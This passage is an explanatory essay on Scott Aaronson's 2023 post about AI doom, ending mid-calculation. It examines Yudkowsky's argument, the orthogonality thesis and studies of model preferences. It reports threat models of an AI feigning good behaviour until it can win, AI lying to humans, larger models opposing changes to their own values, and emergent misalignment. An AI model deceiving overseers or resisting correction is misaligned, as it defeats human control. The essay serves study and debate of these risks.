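# Scott Aaronson's "Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?" and His Case for Moderate Concern

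## The March 2023 post and its comparison of feared AI with bullied outsiders

*Why am I not terrified of AI?* is an essay that the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, in early March 2023. It explains why he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who has warned for decades that a machine much more intelligent than people will probably kill everyone. Aaronson took that danger seriously enough to work on AI safety, but he thought it unlikely, and he wanted AI research to continue with extreme caution. He has since moved much closer to Yudkowsky's view. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face and that he himself had been wrong.

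Aaronson's field is the theory of quantum computers. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast a month after the post, he was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and was spending a year as a visiting scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. There he worked on AI safety, including alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. He had been working on watermarking, planting a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words so that someone who knows the pattern can tell that a machine wrote the text. About two weeks before the March post, he reported in *Should GPT exist?* that his scheme did not have to lower the quality of the text at all, though OpenAI had not deployed it. He was also thinking about cryptographic backdoors, secret inputs through which a model's makers could keep some control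 over it.

That earlier post opens with Sydney, the internal codename for the new chat mode of Microsoft's search engine Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT. Its output had alarmed reporters for a week in February. It included declarations of love for a *New York Times* journalist, explanations of why his wife could not love him as much, and messages berating a *Washington Post* journalist who planned to publish their conversation. Aaronson was mostly fascinated. He wrote that an alien had landed on earth but "hasn't drawn a weapon yet", and that people should hold their fire until they learned more. He put ChatGPT's death toll at zero. He wanted to keep the phrase "dangerous alignment failure" for cases where somebody is actually harmed or gets help with something like fraud, because he feared that the public would otherwise learn to dismiss AI safety. The March post never names Sydney, but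 it builds an argument around the same alien that has done nothing wrong.

### Yudkowsky's doom argument

Aaronson calls the view he is answering "Orthodox". The label goes back to a joke from November 2022. If alignment is a religion, wrote Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, then it has grown large enough to have a Reform branch beside the Orthodox one, which he identified with Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI. The Orthodox argument goes roughly like this:

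1. Companies will keep building more capable AI until one system is far smarter than humanity, and nobody will understand how it works inside.
2. Present methods do not let the builders choose the system's goals. It will end up with some strange goal that nobody intended.
3. Greater intelligence will not correct that goal.
4. The system will kill everyone in pursuing it, because people are in the way or because their atoms are useful. Until it is strong enough to win, it will behave well.

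Yudkowsky gave a short version of his argument at a July 2023 roundtable, whose transcript Aaronson posted. He said that people would end up with something smarter than humanity whose preferences they could not shape, and that if it did not care about them either way, they would probably die. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson reports another of Yudkowsky's comparisons, that the outcome would be something like what humans did to the earlier hominids.

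The third step rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and extracts the iron from human bodies to make more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version with park benches in 1998, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He added that it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build such a thing. Aaronson accepts that a paperclip maximizer could exist, and doubts the thesis only in the form that would matter in practice.

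### "Sad and defeated"

Aaronson does not base his calm on a belief that AI is weak. He begins the March post by complaining about academic colleagues who keep announcing what AI will never do, and he refuses to join them in a position he considers doomed. He also asks whether he is too conformist to endorse a strange idea, and answers that he has said things on his blog that were far more likely to get him into trouble.

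The week before, Aaronson had been in the San Francisco Bay Area, where his friends among the rationalists (a community focused heavily on AI risk that grew largely around Yudkowsky's writing) kept asking why he was not more terrified. Some asked how he could defend OpenAI's existence when its partnership with Microsoft had drawn Google into a race. When he described his safety work and asked whether they would rather he stopped, they said they loved that he was doing it and only wondered why he didn't seem more "sad and defeated". Yudkowsky's own mood was much darker. In Bankless' *Full Transcript* of a podcast interview, he speaks of hearing "the last winds start to blow, the fabric of reality start to fray".

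Aaronson treats the question in his title as one about his mood. He restates the doom argument in words a medieval peasant could follow. In his version, there is an alien among us that may soon be much cleverer than we are, and its cleverness makes it dangerous. It might be plotting to kill us. It has been friendly so far, but that means nothing, since it could be biding its time. Unless we can shackle it completely, we should destroy it before it destroys us.

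Put that way, Aaronson writes, the fear of AI resembles the outlook of every bully who stuffed a nerd into a locker, of Mao Zedong and Pol Pot sending intellectuals into the fields, and of every antisemite back to Haman, whose name Jews would drown out that night at Purim. He has spent his life opposing that outlook. He grew up fighting bullies, as well as school officials who wanted him to do the same rote mathematics as everyone else at the same pace, and he escaped both by leaving high school early and starting college at 15. His parents told him that they had children "in order not to give Hitler what he wanted". All this led him to adopt a rule that when he met people smarter than himself, he would befriend them and learn from them, not resent them. Now his friends were asking him to drop the rule for a superintelligence and "play the bully this time".

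Aaronson acknowledges that the cases differ, and says Yudkowsky could easily list thirty disanalogies. The first is that the gap in intelligence between a school bully and the mathematician Évariste Galois is tiny compared with the gap between Galois and a superintelligence. Aaronson offers the comparison as an emotional answer to the emotional question he had been asked.

Another disanalogy probably matters more than the size of the gap. The peasant's version includes the first and last steps of the doom argument but omits the two in between, which are about goals. Yudkowsky fears the machine because he thinks nobody will have managed to give it goals that leave room for people. Without that reason, the fear does look like dislike of a clever stranger. Aaronson's complaint that he must fear the alien "solely because it's alien and because it's so smart" depends on the word "solely", which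 Yudkowsky would dispute.

The restatement's claim that friendly behaviour means nothing does resemble a prejudice, because no conduct could ever clear the accused. But evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. A harmless AI would act friendly, and so would a hostile one that understood it was still too weak to win. If both are equally likely to act friendly, no amount of friendliness changes the odds. An antisemite reasons the same way about his Jewish neighbours, but centuries of ordinary life beside them should have put his starting odds that they were hostile close to zero, whereas the starting odds for a new kind of machine are still in dispute.

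Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, challenged that ratio in the comments. He wrote that current AI systems do nothing perfectly and still mislabel images at an embarrassing rate after more than a decade of work, so he saw no way for them to become nearly perfect at deceiving people. If hostile systems would sometimes slip, a long clean record is some evidence that the systems aren't hostile. This seems a better reason for calm than the comparison with bullies, and it can be checked against events, though it weakens as the systems get more reliable. The record has also not stayed clean, since by 2025 Aaronson included lying to humans in pursuit of a goal among the things AI systems had already done.

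### Tools or individuals

Adam Treat, another commenter, noticed that Aaronson had switched from writing about AI as a tool to writing about it as an individual. Aaronson explained this by distinguishing two cases. If AI remains a "mere tool", he replied, alignment is a technical problem, and people can hope for progress soon with methods they are already trying, such as backdoors and interpretability (working out what a network is doing from its internals). If people can no longer think of AIs as anything but individuals, alignment becomes more of a philosophical problem, and his thoughts about bullies and aliens become relevant.

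The post describes the same two possibilities. In the first, AI arrives as tools and services that can no more plot against people than Windows 11 can, and AI safety becomes a field like aviation safety or nuclear safety. In the second, humans fight a desperate war against an alien, and Aaronson does not yet know whether he is on the humans' side or the alien's, "or both, or neither". He would at least like to hear the alien's side of the story. He was writing mainly against people who regard near-term safety research as a fig leaf. In a later comment, he concluded that the field would do well to concentrate on the harms of the relatively near future, because he could not be 99% sure that the doom scenario would not happen in his children's lifetimes, and he did not know whose side he should take if superintelligence did come.

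Aaronson's two cases, AI as a tool and AI as an individual, do not cover the one Yudkowsky describes. A system might make plans, conceal them and resist shutdown while having no experiences. It would not be a tool in Aaronson's sense, because a tool like Windows 11 doesn't make plans. It would not have to be an individual either, in the sense that makes bullying wrong, which surely depends on the victim's capacity to suffer. Controlling it would still be a technical problem, though a much harder one than watermarking. Aaronson had allowed for something like this in February, when he described GPT as a golem, closer to "the embodied spirit of all the words on the Internet" than to a coherent self, and left open whether it could ever become sentient. The advice about near-term harms is sensible if AI is a tool, but it gets little support if AI is an individual, because a person who can't decide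 which side to take in a war still has every reason to work on preventing it.

### Never building it in the first place

A commenter called dankane made the most damaging objection to the comparison. He wrote that any alignment strategy includes being careful about which AIs to create at all. A couple who decide against having children because they are unsure how things would turn out are quite different from a bully who beats up a nerd to keep him from gaining power later. Aaronson accepted the point but then qualified it. To him, preventing nerds from existing seemed less bad than killing them, but still bad, and the Nazis would have been evil even if they had "merely" sterilized Jews. Dankane answered that sterilization is wrong because it takes away other people's freedom to have children, whereas nobody blames a couple for choosing not to have any.

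Dankane seems to be right about this, and Aaronson came close to agreeing when a commenter named fred asked how Aaronson could support abortion rights yet worry about terminating an AI. Aaronson said the analogue of abortion rights would be the right of every person and company to refrain from creating a superintelligence, which he wholeheartedly endorsed. Fred objected that refraining from creating something is different from creating it and then asking whether to end it. Aaronson, with a grin, extended the right to people who have written the code and prefer not to run it.

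These concessions narrow the comparison. It is not an argument against a laboratory's decision not to build AI. A government ban would restrict a company's freedom, but that can be debated without comparing AI to bullied outsiders. The comparison still applies to minds that already exist, if any AI has one. Michael M, a reader who shared Aaronson's unease, thought that keeping a superintelligence as a servant with no independent desires would be like having a child who exceeds you in every way and must stay a child forever. But his argument concerns what people would owe such a mind, and they could owe it a great deal even if it were dangerous to them.

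### Whose side to take

The commenter hnau had a different reason for thinking sympathy for the alien was misplaced. He wrote that the truths of physics are cold and evolution is ruthless, and asked why an intelligence that understands everything and needs nothing from you should be even slightly compatible with your values. Aaronson asked in reply whether, if an intelligence that really understood everything concluded that he should not exist, he shouldn't want not to exist, or at least want to want it. Hnau said that he would resist anyway, and that he and Aaronson were starting from different premises. Aaronson then accused him of a sleight of hand. He argued that there may be no ultimate reason for anyone to exist, but there is no ultimate reason against it either, and a being that understood everything would presumably see both. If it judged that you positively should not exist, you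 could not call it wrong without denying that it understood everything. He added that the Nazis who marked the Jews of the Warsaw ghetto for death had been as far from rational as possible.

This argument is clever, but it addresses a scenario that Yudkowsky never proposed. In the doom argument, the machine kills people because it has a use for their atoms, not because it has decided that they shouldn't exist. Another commenter, TGGP, made the same point by citing species that humans drove to extinction without malice, destroying their habitats because the land was more useful for something else. To get from "it understands everything" to "its victims should agree with it", Aaronson has to assume moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. He also has to assume that any mind that grasps those truths will be motivated by them, which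 is a much stronger assumption.

Yudkowsky had once believed that. A reader named Jordan found his 1998 contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. The Singularity is the point at which intelligent machines start building more intelligent ones in a runaway process. "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," Yudkowsky warned, and if it came down to Us or Them, he was with Them. The essay also contains a version of Aaronson's question to hnau. Yudkowsky argued that if superintelligences exterminated someone, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, if upgraded to their level, would help. He noted at the time that his position assumed moral questions have true answers, and that if they don't, he might be "suicidally wrong".

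Yudkowsky later came to think that his 1998 essay was mistaken. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he wrote that he had assumed, without ever thinking to state it, that whatever reasoning would compel an arbitrary mind to act is what people mean by "right". Without that assumption, a machine can understand everything, make no mistake, and still do something terrible. Yudkowsky's change of mind is not proof in itself, but his reason for it applies to Aaronson's reply as much as to the 1998 essay.

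### Feelings as evidence

Anthony Sinclair's objection was ruder. He accused rationalists of a kind of nerd identity politics, in which people still see themselves as victims even though they have billions of dollars at their disposal and could change billions of lives. He wrote that this belief is what makes them effective bullies, and that Aaronson was in his forties and nobody was stuffing him into a locker any more. Aaronson asked whether Sinclair would tell people who had suffered other kinds of childhood abuse to "just get over it". That is a fair answer to the tone, but a gentler commenter who found Sinclair's phrasing disgusting still saw some truth in what he said. The truth may be that the comparison casts a product of some of the world's most powerful companies as the weak child. Whatever ChatGPT's inner life, the people who built and sold it held the power in March 2023. Aaronson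 more or less agreed when another reader made this point, saying that for the near future he worried much more about terrible people misusing AI than about AI forming terrible intentions of its own.

Two months after the post, Aaronson supplied a standard for judging an emotional answer as evidence about the risk. In *Reform AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk in Montenegro, Aaronson (2023) wrote that progress in science generally takes data or a clear mathematical theory, or at any rate "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong". The bullying comparison provides no such external check, though it does explain why he and his friends could feel differently about the same news. Fear of clever outsiders has an appalling history, so anyone who feels it should re-examine the grounds for it, but warmth towards clever outsiders needs the same scrutiny. Aaronson calls his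 own attitude a kind of programming, and says he is probably only slightly more able to deviate from it than the paperclip maximizer is from its goal.

Aaronson acknowledged these limits in the comments. He thought people could learn very little about future AI by sitting and thinking, so when he tried, he was more likely to report his reactions to AI than facts about it. Dankane asked why, in that case, introspection should make him confident that powerful AIs would have human-like values. Aaronson said he was far from confident. His "uncertain analogies" only lowered his probability that AI destroys the world, until he could not say whether it was higher or lower than the probability that AI saves it. But that still treats analogies as evidence, and the bullying comparison provides none, because it concerns how people should treat a clever stranger, not what the stranger will do. To predict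 that, he would need an analogy about how minds acquire their goals, and he looked for one in the effects of education on people.

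## Does intelligence improve goals? The Second World War, ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's reply

The third step of the doom argument is that greater intelligence will not correct a bad goal. Aaronson doubts this because he thinks learning has made people morally better as well as more capable, and he expects something similar of the machines they are likely to build.

### Two versions of the orthogonality thesis

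When Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, he described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary" (quoted in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*). Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page that Yudkowsky referred Aaronson to, divides the thesis into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a paperclip maximizer is one of the possible mind designs. The strong form adds that such a mind need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own workings. If aliens offered people a million dollars per paperclip, people would have no special trouble planning how to make a great many, and a mind that simply wanted paperclips could use the same plans.

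Both forms of the thesis leave open whether researchers would want to build a paperclip maximizer or a kind machine. Aaronson rejects the "practically-relevant version", in which intelligence and goals also diverge easily in the minds people are likely to build. He proposes instead the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can diverge widely but that separating them completely takes work. He writes that some people with an IQ of 180 have mastered philosophy, literature and science and now care mostly about orgasms or heroin. But when intelligence and goals are that far apart, he argues, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart".

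The name is a joke about geometry, but it can be taken literally. Suppose you could score minds for intelligence and for the goodness of their goals. Statisticians can represent the two sets of scores as arrows, with the correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between them. At 90 degrees the correlation is zero, so a mind's intelligence doesn't help you predict how good its goals are. At 80 degrees it is about 0.17, which would refute strict independence, but many brilliant minds could still have terrible goals. Aaronson never gives an angle, though his optimism depends heavily on its size.

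### The argument from education

His argument against the practical version goes roughly like this:

1. Education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them.
2. If the practical version were true, nobody could count on education to do that. It would make good people better at doing good and bad people better at doing harm.
3. So the practical version is false.

To support the first premise, Aaronson cites the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights, which he credits to education widening people's empathy. He allows for exceptions, such as A. Q. Khan, who worked on Pakistan's bomb. Aaronson thinks the world would have been better off if Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons.

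The second premise is the doubtful one. Joshua Zelinsky, a commenter, replied that you can value education because the typical human brain is built so that learning brings people closer to good values, but that this is a fact about one very specific type of brain. A child who learns how much stealing hurts the victim may stop stealing, but only because the child already cared a little about other people. So the practical version could be false of nearly all humans and still true of machines, and Aaronson needs another reason to think machines will resemble us in this way.

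### The war as a test

Aaronson calls the Second World War "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people. The Allies had von Neumann, Fermi, Turing and dozens of others to build weapons and break codes, as well as the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. The Nazis had professors too, but Aaronson considers them mostly mediocrities who resented better colleagues such as Planck and Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. He says the war is perhaps his best reason for optimism.

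Several commenters explained the Allied victory differently. Noah agreed that refugee scientists had helped the United States, but pointed out that the Red Army did by far the most fighting against the Nazis, for a totalitarian state whose leader kept purging intellectuals. TGGP thought the Axis lost because it had taken on empires that controlled most of the world's surface, and the smaller side usually loses, as it did in the First World War, when no fascists were involved. If either is right, the Allies would probably have won whether or not intelligence goes with morality, so their victory is weak evidence that it does, and it would be limited evidence anyway because it is only one war.

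Aaronson's account also addresses a different causal question from the doom argument. He describes how a decent country attracts clever people, whereas the doom argument concerns whether becoming cleverer makes a mind more decent. A superintelligence might not need to recruit anyone. Another commenter, Quill, noted that wanting freedom or safety, as many refugees from the Nazis did, does not necessarily make a person more moral. A country that persecutes its physicists will lose them even if they are no more moral than anyone else.

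Tom Bouely looked at individual scientists instead of countries. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson made important contributions to biology and statistics and were also founding advocates of eugenics. The chemist Fritz Haber turned chlorine into a weapon for the German army in the First World War. Talented Nazi engineers designed the rockets that fell on Britain, knowing that concentration camp prisoners were building them. Another commenter, gmoo, added from memory that von Neumann, who is on Aaronson's list, had advocated a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Aaronson answered Bouely that the good guys had better scientists who built better weapons. This reply compares the two sides' abilities but doesn't rebut Bouely's examples.

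He also says that, in his experience, kindliness has no correlation with education or intelligence. A different quality, "making morally justified decisions even in novel or unfamiliar situations", does correlate with both, though neither is necessary or sufficient for it. This seems true of people, but it concedes a lot to Yudkowsky, who thinks the machine will lack something close to kindliness. Sound judgement in a new situation is partly a skill, and someone who wants to do right will use it to do right. If intelligence improves judgement but not kindliness, a superintelligence could be excellent at working out what a good person would do and have no wish to do it.

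A reader called Lattice argued that Aaronson's thesis, if true, would make AI more dangerous. If intelligent people tend to be more moral, AI would lend intellect to people without the morals that normally come with it, and the world would get "a billion racist Shakespeares" well before a superintelligence. This assumes that the AI does whatever its user asks. If a model's own goals improved with its intelligence, it would refuse some of those requests, but then it would no longer be a mere tool. Aaronson could accept most of this argument, since he already worried more about bad people misusing AI than about AI with bad intentions, but it still gives him a reason to be less calm.

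### ChatGPT and the single goal

Aaronson expected the reply that human history is irrelevant to a machine programmed to maximize paperclips, and he answered it by asking what ChatGPT's goal is. You could say its goal is to be friendly, helpful and inoffensive, or to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) with as little error as possible, "or both, or neither". Most people don't pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else either. Future AIs, he suggests, might have partial goals, malleable goals, or goals that differ depending on how you look at them.

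Barak agreed, and added that reducing the risk would be much easier if AIs did stick to maximizing whatever function people gave them. But a system without one overriding goal can still be dangerous if it is powerful enough and some of its goals are bad for people. The commenter raginrayguns recalled the Martians in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, who may or may not destroy the Earth for reasons closer to art criticism than to any fixed plan.

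### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson's evidence was "all within humans", who mostly share the same emotions and desires, reflect on themselves from similar angles and, in recent times, have a lot of culture in common. He argued that intelligence may not affect an utterly alien mind's motives the way it affects ours. It might well change them, but in directions that depend on where the alien started. Another commenter, Jisk, guessed that all the differences between Hitler, Gandhi and Bertrand Russell lie within about 5% of human values, whereas an AI might share 20% of those values by default and perhaps another 20% through training. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a trend across a narrow range of minds might not hold outside it.

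Aaronson doubted that a machine could master moral philosophy without ever using it to question its paperclip directive. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would reflect on itself. But he argued that there are "multiple fixpoints of reflection", or stable end points, and that the machine would not reach one that is friendly to people from where it starts.

Let $f$ stand for reflection, which takes an agent's current goal and returns the goal the agent would choose after thinking it over. A goal $g$ is a stable end point if $f(g) = g$. Suppose a doctor, Anna, cares only about curing patients, and a machine cares only about making paperclips. Someone offers each of them a pill that would replace its goal with the other's. Anna expects to cure 100 patients a year if she refuses and none if she accepts, so she refuses. The machine expects to make a million paperclips if it refuses and none if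 it accepts, so it refuses too. Neither has made a mistake, and each endorses the goal it started with. More intelligence would improve their estimates but leave both decisions unchanged. In Arbital's version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, for the same reason.

The example works because Anna and the machine each have one settled goal by which to judge the pill. A mind with half-formed, conflicting goals has no single standard to judge by, so reflection can change its goals, as education changes people's. This supports Aaronson's argument if future AIs have the malleable goals he expects. But the goals such a mind ends up with still depend on the goals it starts with, and its malleability is reassuring only if those starting goals are close to human values.

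Aaronson replied that he had never denied that paperclip-maximizing superintelligences exist among all possible designs. His claim was only about the minds that people are likely or able to design. He expected these to be more like GPT, learning about the world and about what they ought to do in it "as part of the same package". He left it to Yudkowsky to decide whether he was rejecting the strong form of the thesis or something that needed a new name. He also said that introspection could hardly supply evidence about any minds but human ones.

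This is a better argument than the one in the post, which was that intelligence improves goals. The argument in the reply is that a machine gets decent goals because it learns them from people along with everything else. A commenter named Christopher thought that ChatGPT favors morality because its makers trained it to, and that more intelligence only gives a mind a better grasp of whatever its training rewarded. If he is right, the AIs people are likely to build may turn out decent for now, but because of their training, and a company that trained its model differently could get a more intelligent one with worse goals. Guy Gauvin doubted that even ChatGPT had these values, and thought it had only learned morality as a set of facts to cross-reference.

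### Would a wise machine be a good one?

Aaronson also wrote that he was just enough of a moral realist to think that a superintelligence would not harvest the iron from our blood if "the pursuit and application of wisdom" were one of its goals. This argument depends largely on its condition, which gives the machine a good goal to begin with. RobertW also pointed out in the comments that an AI able to master human ethics could invent and master any number of other value systems, so it would need some reason to be moved by ours.

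A bolder defence of Aaronson's view states it without the "if". It uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This seems irrational, and a fully rational person would presumably drop the exception. Similarly, the defence goes, a mind far more intelligent than any human would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It would have to understand abstract mathematical truths to take over the world, so it could probably understand moral truths too, and because it was rational, it would act on them.

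The best rebuttal disputes the argument's last step, the assumption that any mind that knows what is right will care about it. Yudkowsky had abandoned this assumption by 2008. Psychopaths can often reason well about what other people expect of them, but follow the rules only when it suits them. Moral realism and the orthogonality thesis are therefore compatible, as Arbital explains. A paperclip maximizer could predict very accurately what people will say about goodness and still choose its actions by counting paperclips.

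Parfit's case doesn't close this gap. The man already cares about his own pain, and reasoning only removes an arbitrary exception to that concern. A paperclip maximizer may have no concern for pain that reasoning could extend. Defenders can answer that recognizing an aim as irrational is enough to move a rational mind, but this adds the premise that is in dispute.

### Experiments on the goals of language models

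The commenter Jeff Starr proposed a test of Aaronson's idea. If models become kinder to people as they become more capable, GPT-5 should need less fine-tuning (additional training that adjusts a model's behaviour) than GPT-4 to reduce hurtful speech, assuming both learned from the same initial data. The comparison is hard to run because successive models rarely share the same data, but researchers have since measured how models' preferences change with capability.

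Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and then looked for a scale of values that would explain the answers. In their model, each outcome $x$ has a utility that varies around an average $m_x$ with variance $s_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

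$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap between the averages into a probability: one half if there is no gap, and close to one if the gap is large. A good fit means that the choices hang together like those of someone with a consistent ranking.

The fit improved as the models got larger. Contradictory cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. When these models were asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, their answers matched their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The more capable models also had values more similar to one another's, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data.

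This supports part of the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, because in these models you can infer something about a model's preferences from its capability. But more capable models don't necessarily have better preferences. They were generally less drawn to coercive power, as Aaronson might have predicted, but GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to changes in their own values. When the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, larger models tended to dislike the flip more when the original preference was stronger. This looks a little like Gandhi refusing the pill, although Mazeika and colleagues caution that it does not show models actively resisting such changes.

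A consistent ranking is compatible with Aaronson's remarks about ChatGPT, because a ranking can take in hundreds of different concerns. More direct evidence on single-minded pursuit comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. If a model answers the same question thirty times and makes the same mistake each time, its error is all bias. If its wrong answers are scattered, much of the error is variance. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

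$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least thirty samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these networks bigger reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

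Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a bad goal, which is close to Aaronson's first scenario, in which AI safety resembles aviation safety. This counts against a single-minded paperclip maximizer emerging from present methods, but it doesn't support the idea that intelligence improves goals, since being erratic doesn't make a machine wiser. The tasks had known right answers, and the researchers believed that the models' training had aimed at roughly the right thing. They worry that if training aims at the wrong thing, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

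Mazeika and colleagues found preferences growing more coherent, while Hägele and colleagues found behaviour on hard tasks growing less coherent. These findings are compatible, since a model could rank outcomes consistently and still behave incoherently during a long task. Mazeika and colleagues mostly collected one-letter answers, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence in long chains of reasoning and action. Error correction could reduce that incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. They note that this is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo its actions. But to the extent that better systems learn to catch their own random mistakes, more of their remaining errors will be consistent ones.

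Aaronson suggests that models learn facts and values in one package. This idea is relevant to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave across many unrelated subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how it would score on particular questions. So a model's values do seem to be connected, much as Aaronson supposed. But they can also turn bad together, and narrow fine-tuning is sometimes enough to cause this, whereas the Pretty Large Angle Thesis would suggest that separating intelligence from good goals takes considerable effort.

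How much this counts against him depends on whether the altered models stay intelligent. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the format of the answers, and it changes when different judges score the same outputs. Earlier measurements also failed to separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, and a model that has become worse at everything doesn't show that intelligence can exist without good goals. The paper's benchmark therefore measures capability and coherence as well as eight kinds of misbehaviour, and compares each harmful fine-tuning with a harmless one. If a model kept its capability but lost its good behaviour under such a test, it would be a clear example of intelligence being easily separated from good goals, which Aaronson doubts can happen.

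## The 2% estimate and the advice to proceed with extreme caution

Aaronson could favour AI research without being sure that a machine would have decent goals, as long as he thought the danger small enough and the likely benefits large enough. He gave one figure for the risk he would accept and another for the risk he expected. Both were about 2%, and readers mistook the first for the second.

### The risk he would accept

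In February 2023, Aaronson imagined what a GPT-7 or GPT-8 might explain, such as the quantum theory of gravity, what came before the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. He wouldn't want the answers if everyone died right after, but he would accept some risk to get them. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which civilization never recovers) that the person would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

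This figure describes what he values. It doesn't tell anyone how dangerous he thinks AI is. Let $L$ be the badness of the catastrophe and $G$ the value of the answers. Someone whose limit is exactly 2% is indifferent between leaving things as they are and taking a gamble with a 2% chance of $L$ and a 98% chance of $G$, so

$$0.02\,L = 0.98\,G, \qquad L = 49\,G.$$

For that person, losing civilization is 49 times as bad as learning the answers is good. The bargain also assumes that AI will certainly supply the answers if there is no catastrophe. If AI had a 50% chance of supplying them, that person should accept a risk of only about 1%.

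Tom Bouely, the commenter who had listed brilliant scientists with terrible aims, thought 2% was insane and asked whether Aaronson would bet his children's lives at those odds. Aaronson replied that the answers might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them. According to Aaronson, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is far closer to Yudkowsky's view, found a limit of 2% completely fine or even low. Mowshowitz's only objection was that the real probability of doom was much higher, so the two could agree on the limit and still disagree about whether to build the machine.

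### What the 2% forecast covers

Mowshowitz had also asked why Aaronson put the risk at "merely" 2%. Aaronson had never said that he did, and when he thought it over, he found that his answer depended heavily on the question. He ended up answering four:

| Question | Aaronson's answer in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Will an existential catastrophe happen in the coming century, whatever the cause? | Far more likely than 2%, even before AI |
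| If one happens, will AI be involved in some way? | He expects so |
| Will the generative AI race play a central causal role in human extinction? | About 2% |
| Will the same race play a central causal role in saving humanity? | About as likely, maybe more |

The first answer reflects his older fears about nuclear war, climate change and collapsing ecosystems. The second follows from his expectation that AI will become part of everything civilization does. He first asks whether AI has already brought down American democracy. He finds it plausible that Donald Trump would not have won in 2016 without Facebook's recommendation algorithm, but most people wouldn't call the algorithm the main cause. Similarly, he expects that if civilization ends, the survivors will still be arguing about how much AI had to do with it.

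The 2% is a probability of extinction, though, so it excludes outcomes in which the AI race permanently wrecks civilization but leaves a few survivors. The Faust parameter covers both kinds of outcome. Aaronson's probability that the race causes an existential catastrophe should therefore be somewhat above 2%, and so above the limit he had suggested two weeks earlier. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the Faust bargain offers only knowledge, whereas he thinks AI might also prevent other catastrophes. But it means his case depends heavily on the fourth answer.

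### When proceeding lowers the total risk

Aaronson concluded that AI research should continue, "with extreme caution, but proceeding", which he considered a moderate position. In February he had described two camps that despised each other, one worried about bias, misinformation and corporate greed and the other about the end of all life. He observed that both were coming to favour shutting down generative AI. In March he recommended a post by Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's former co-blogger, that reached some of the same conclusions as his own, and called Hanson "my fellow moderate", a phrase he acknowledged was unusual. The two later debated the subject, as the title of Aaronson's *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* suggests.

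Some invented numbers show what the comparison requires. Let $b$ be the chance of extinction this century if nobody builds advanced AI, $r$ the chance that AI prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened, and $a$ the chance that AI causes one that would not. The total risk with AI is

$$R = b - r + a.$$

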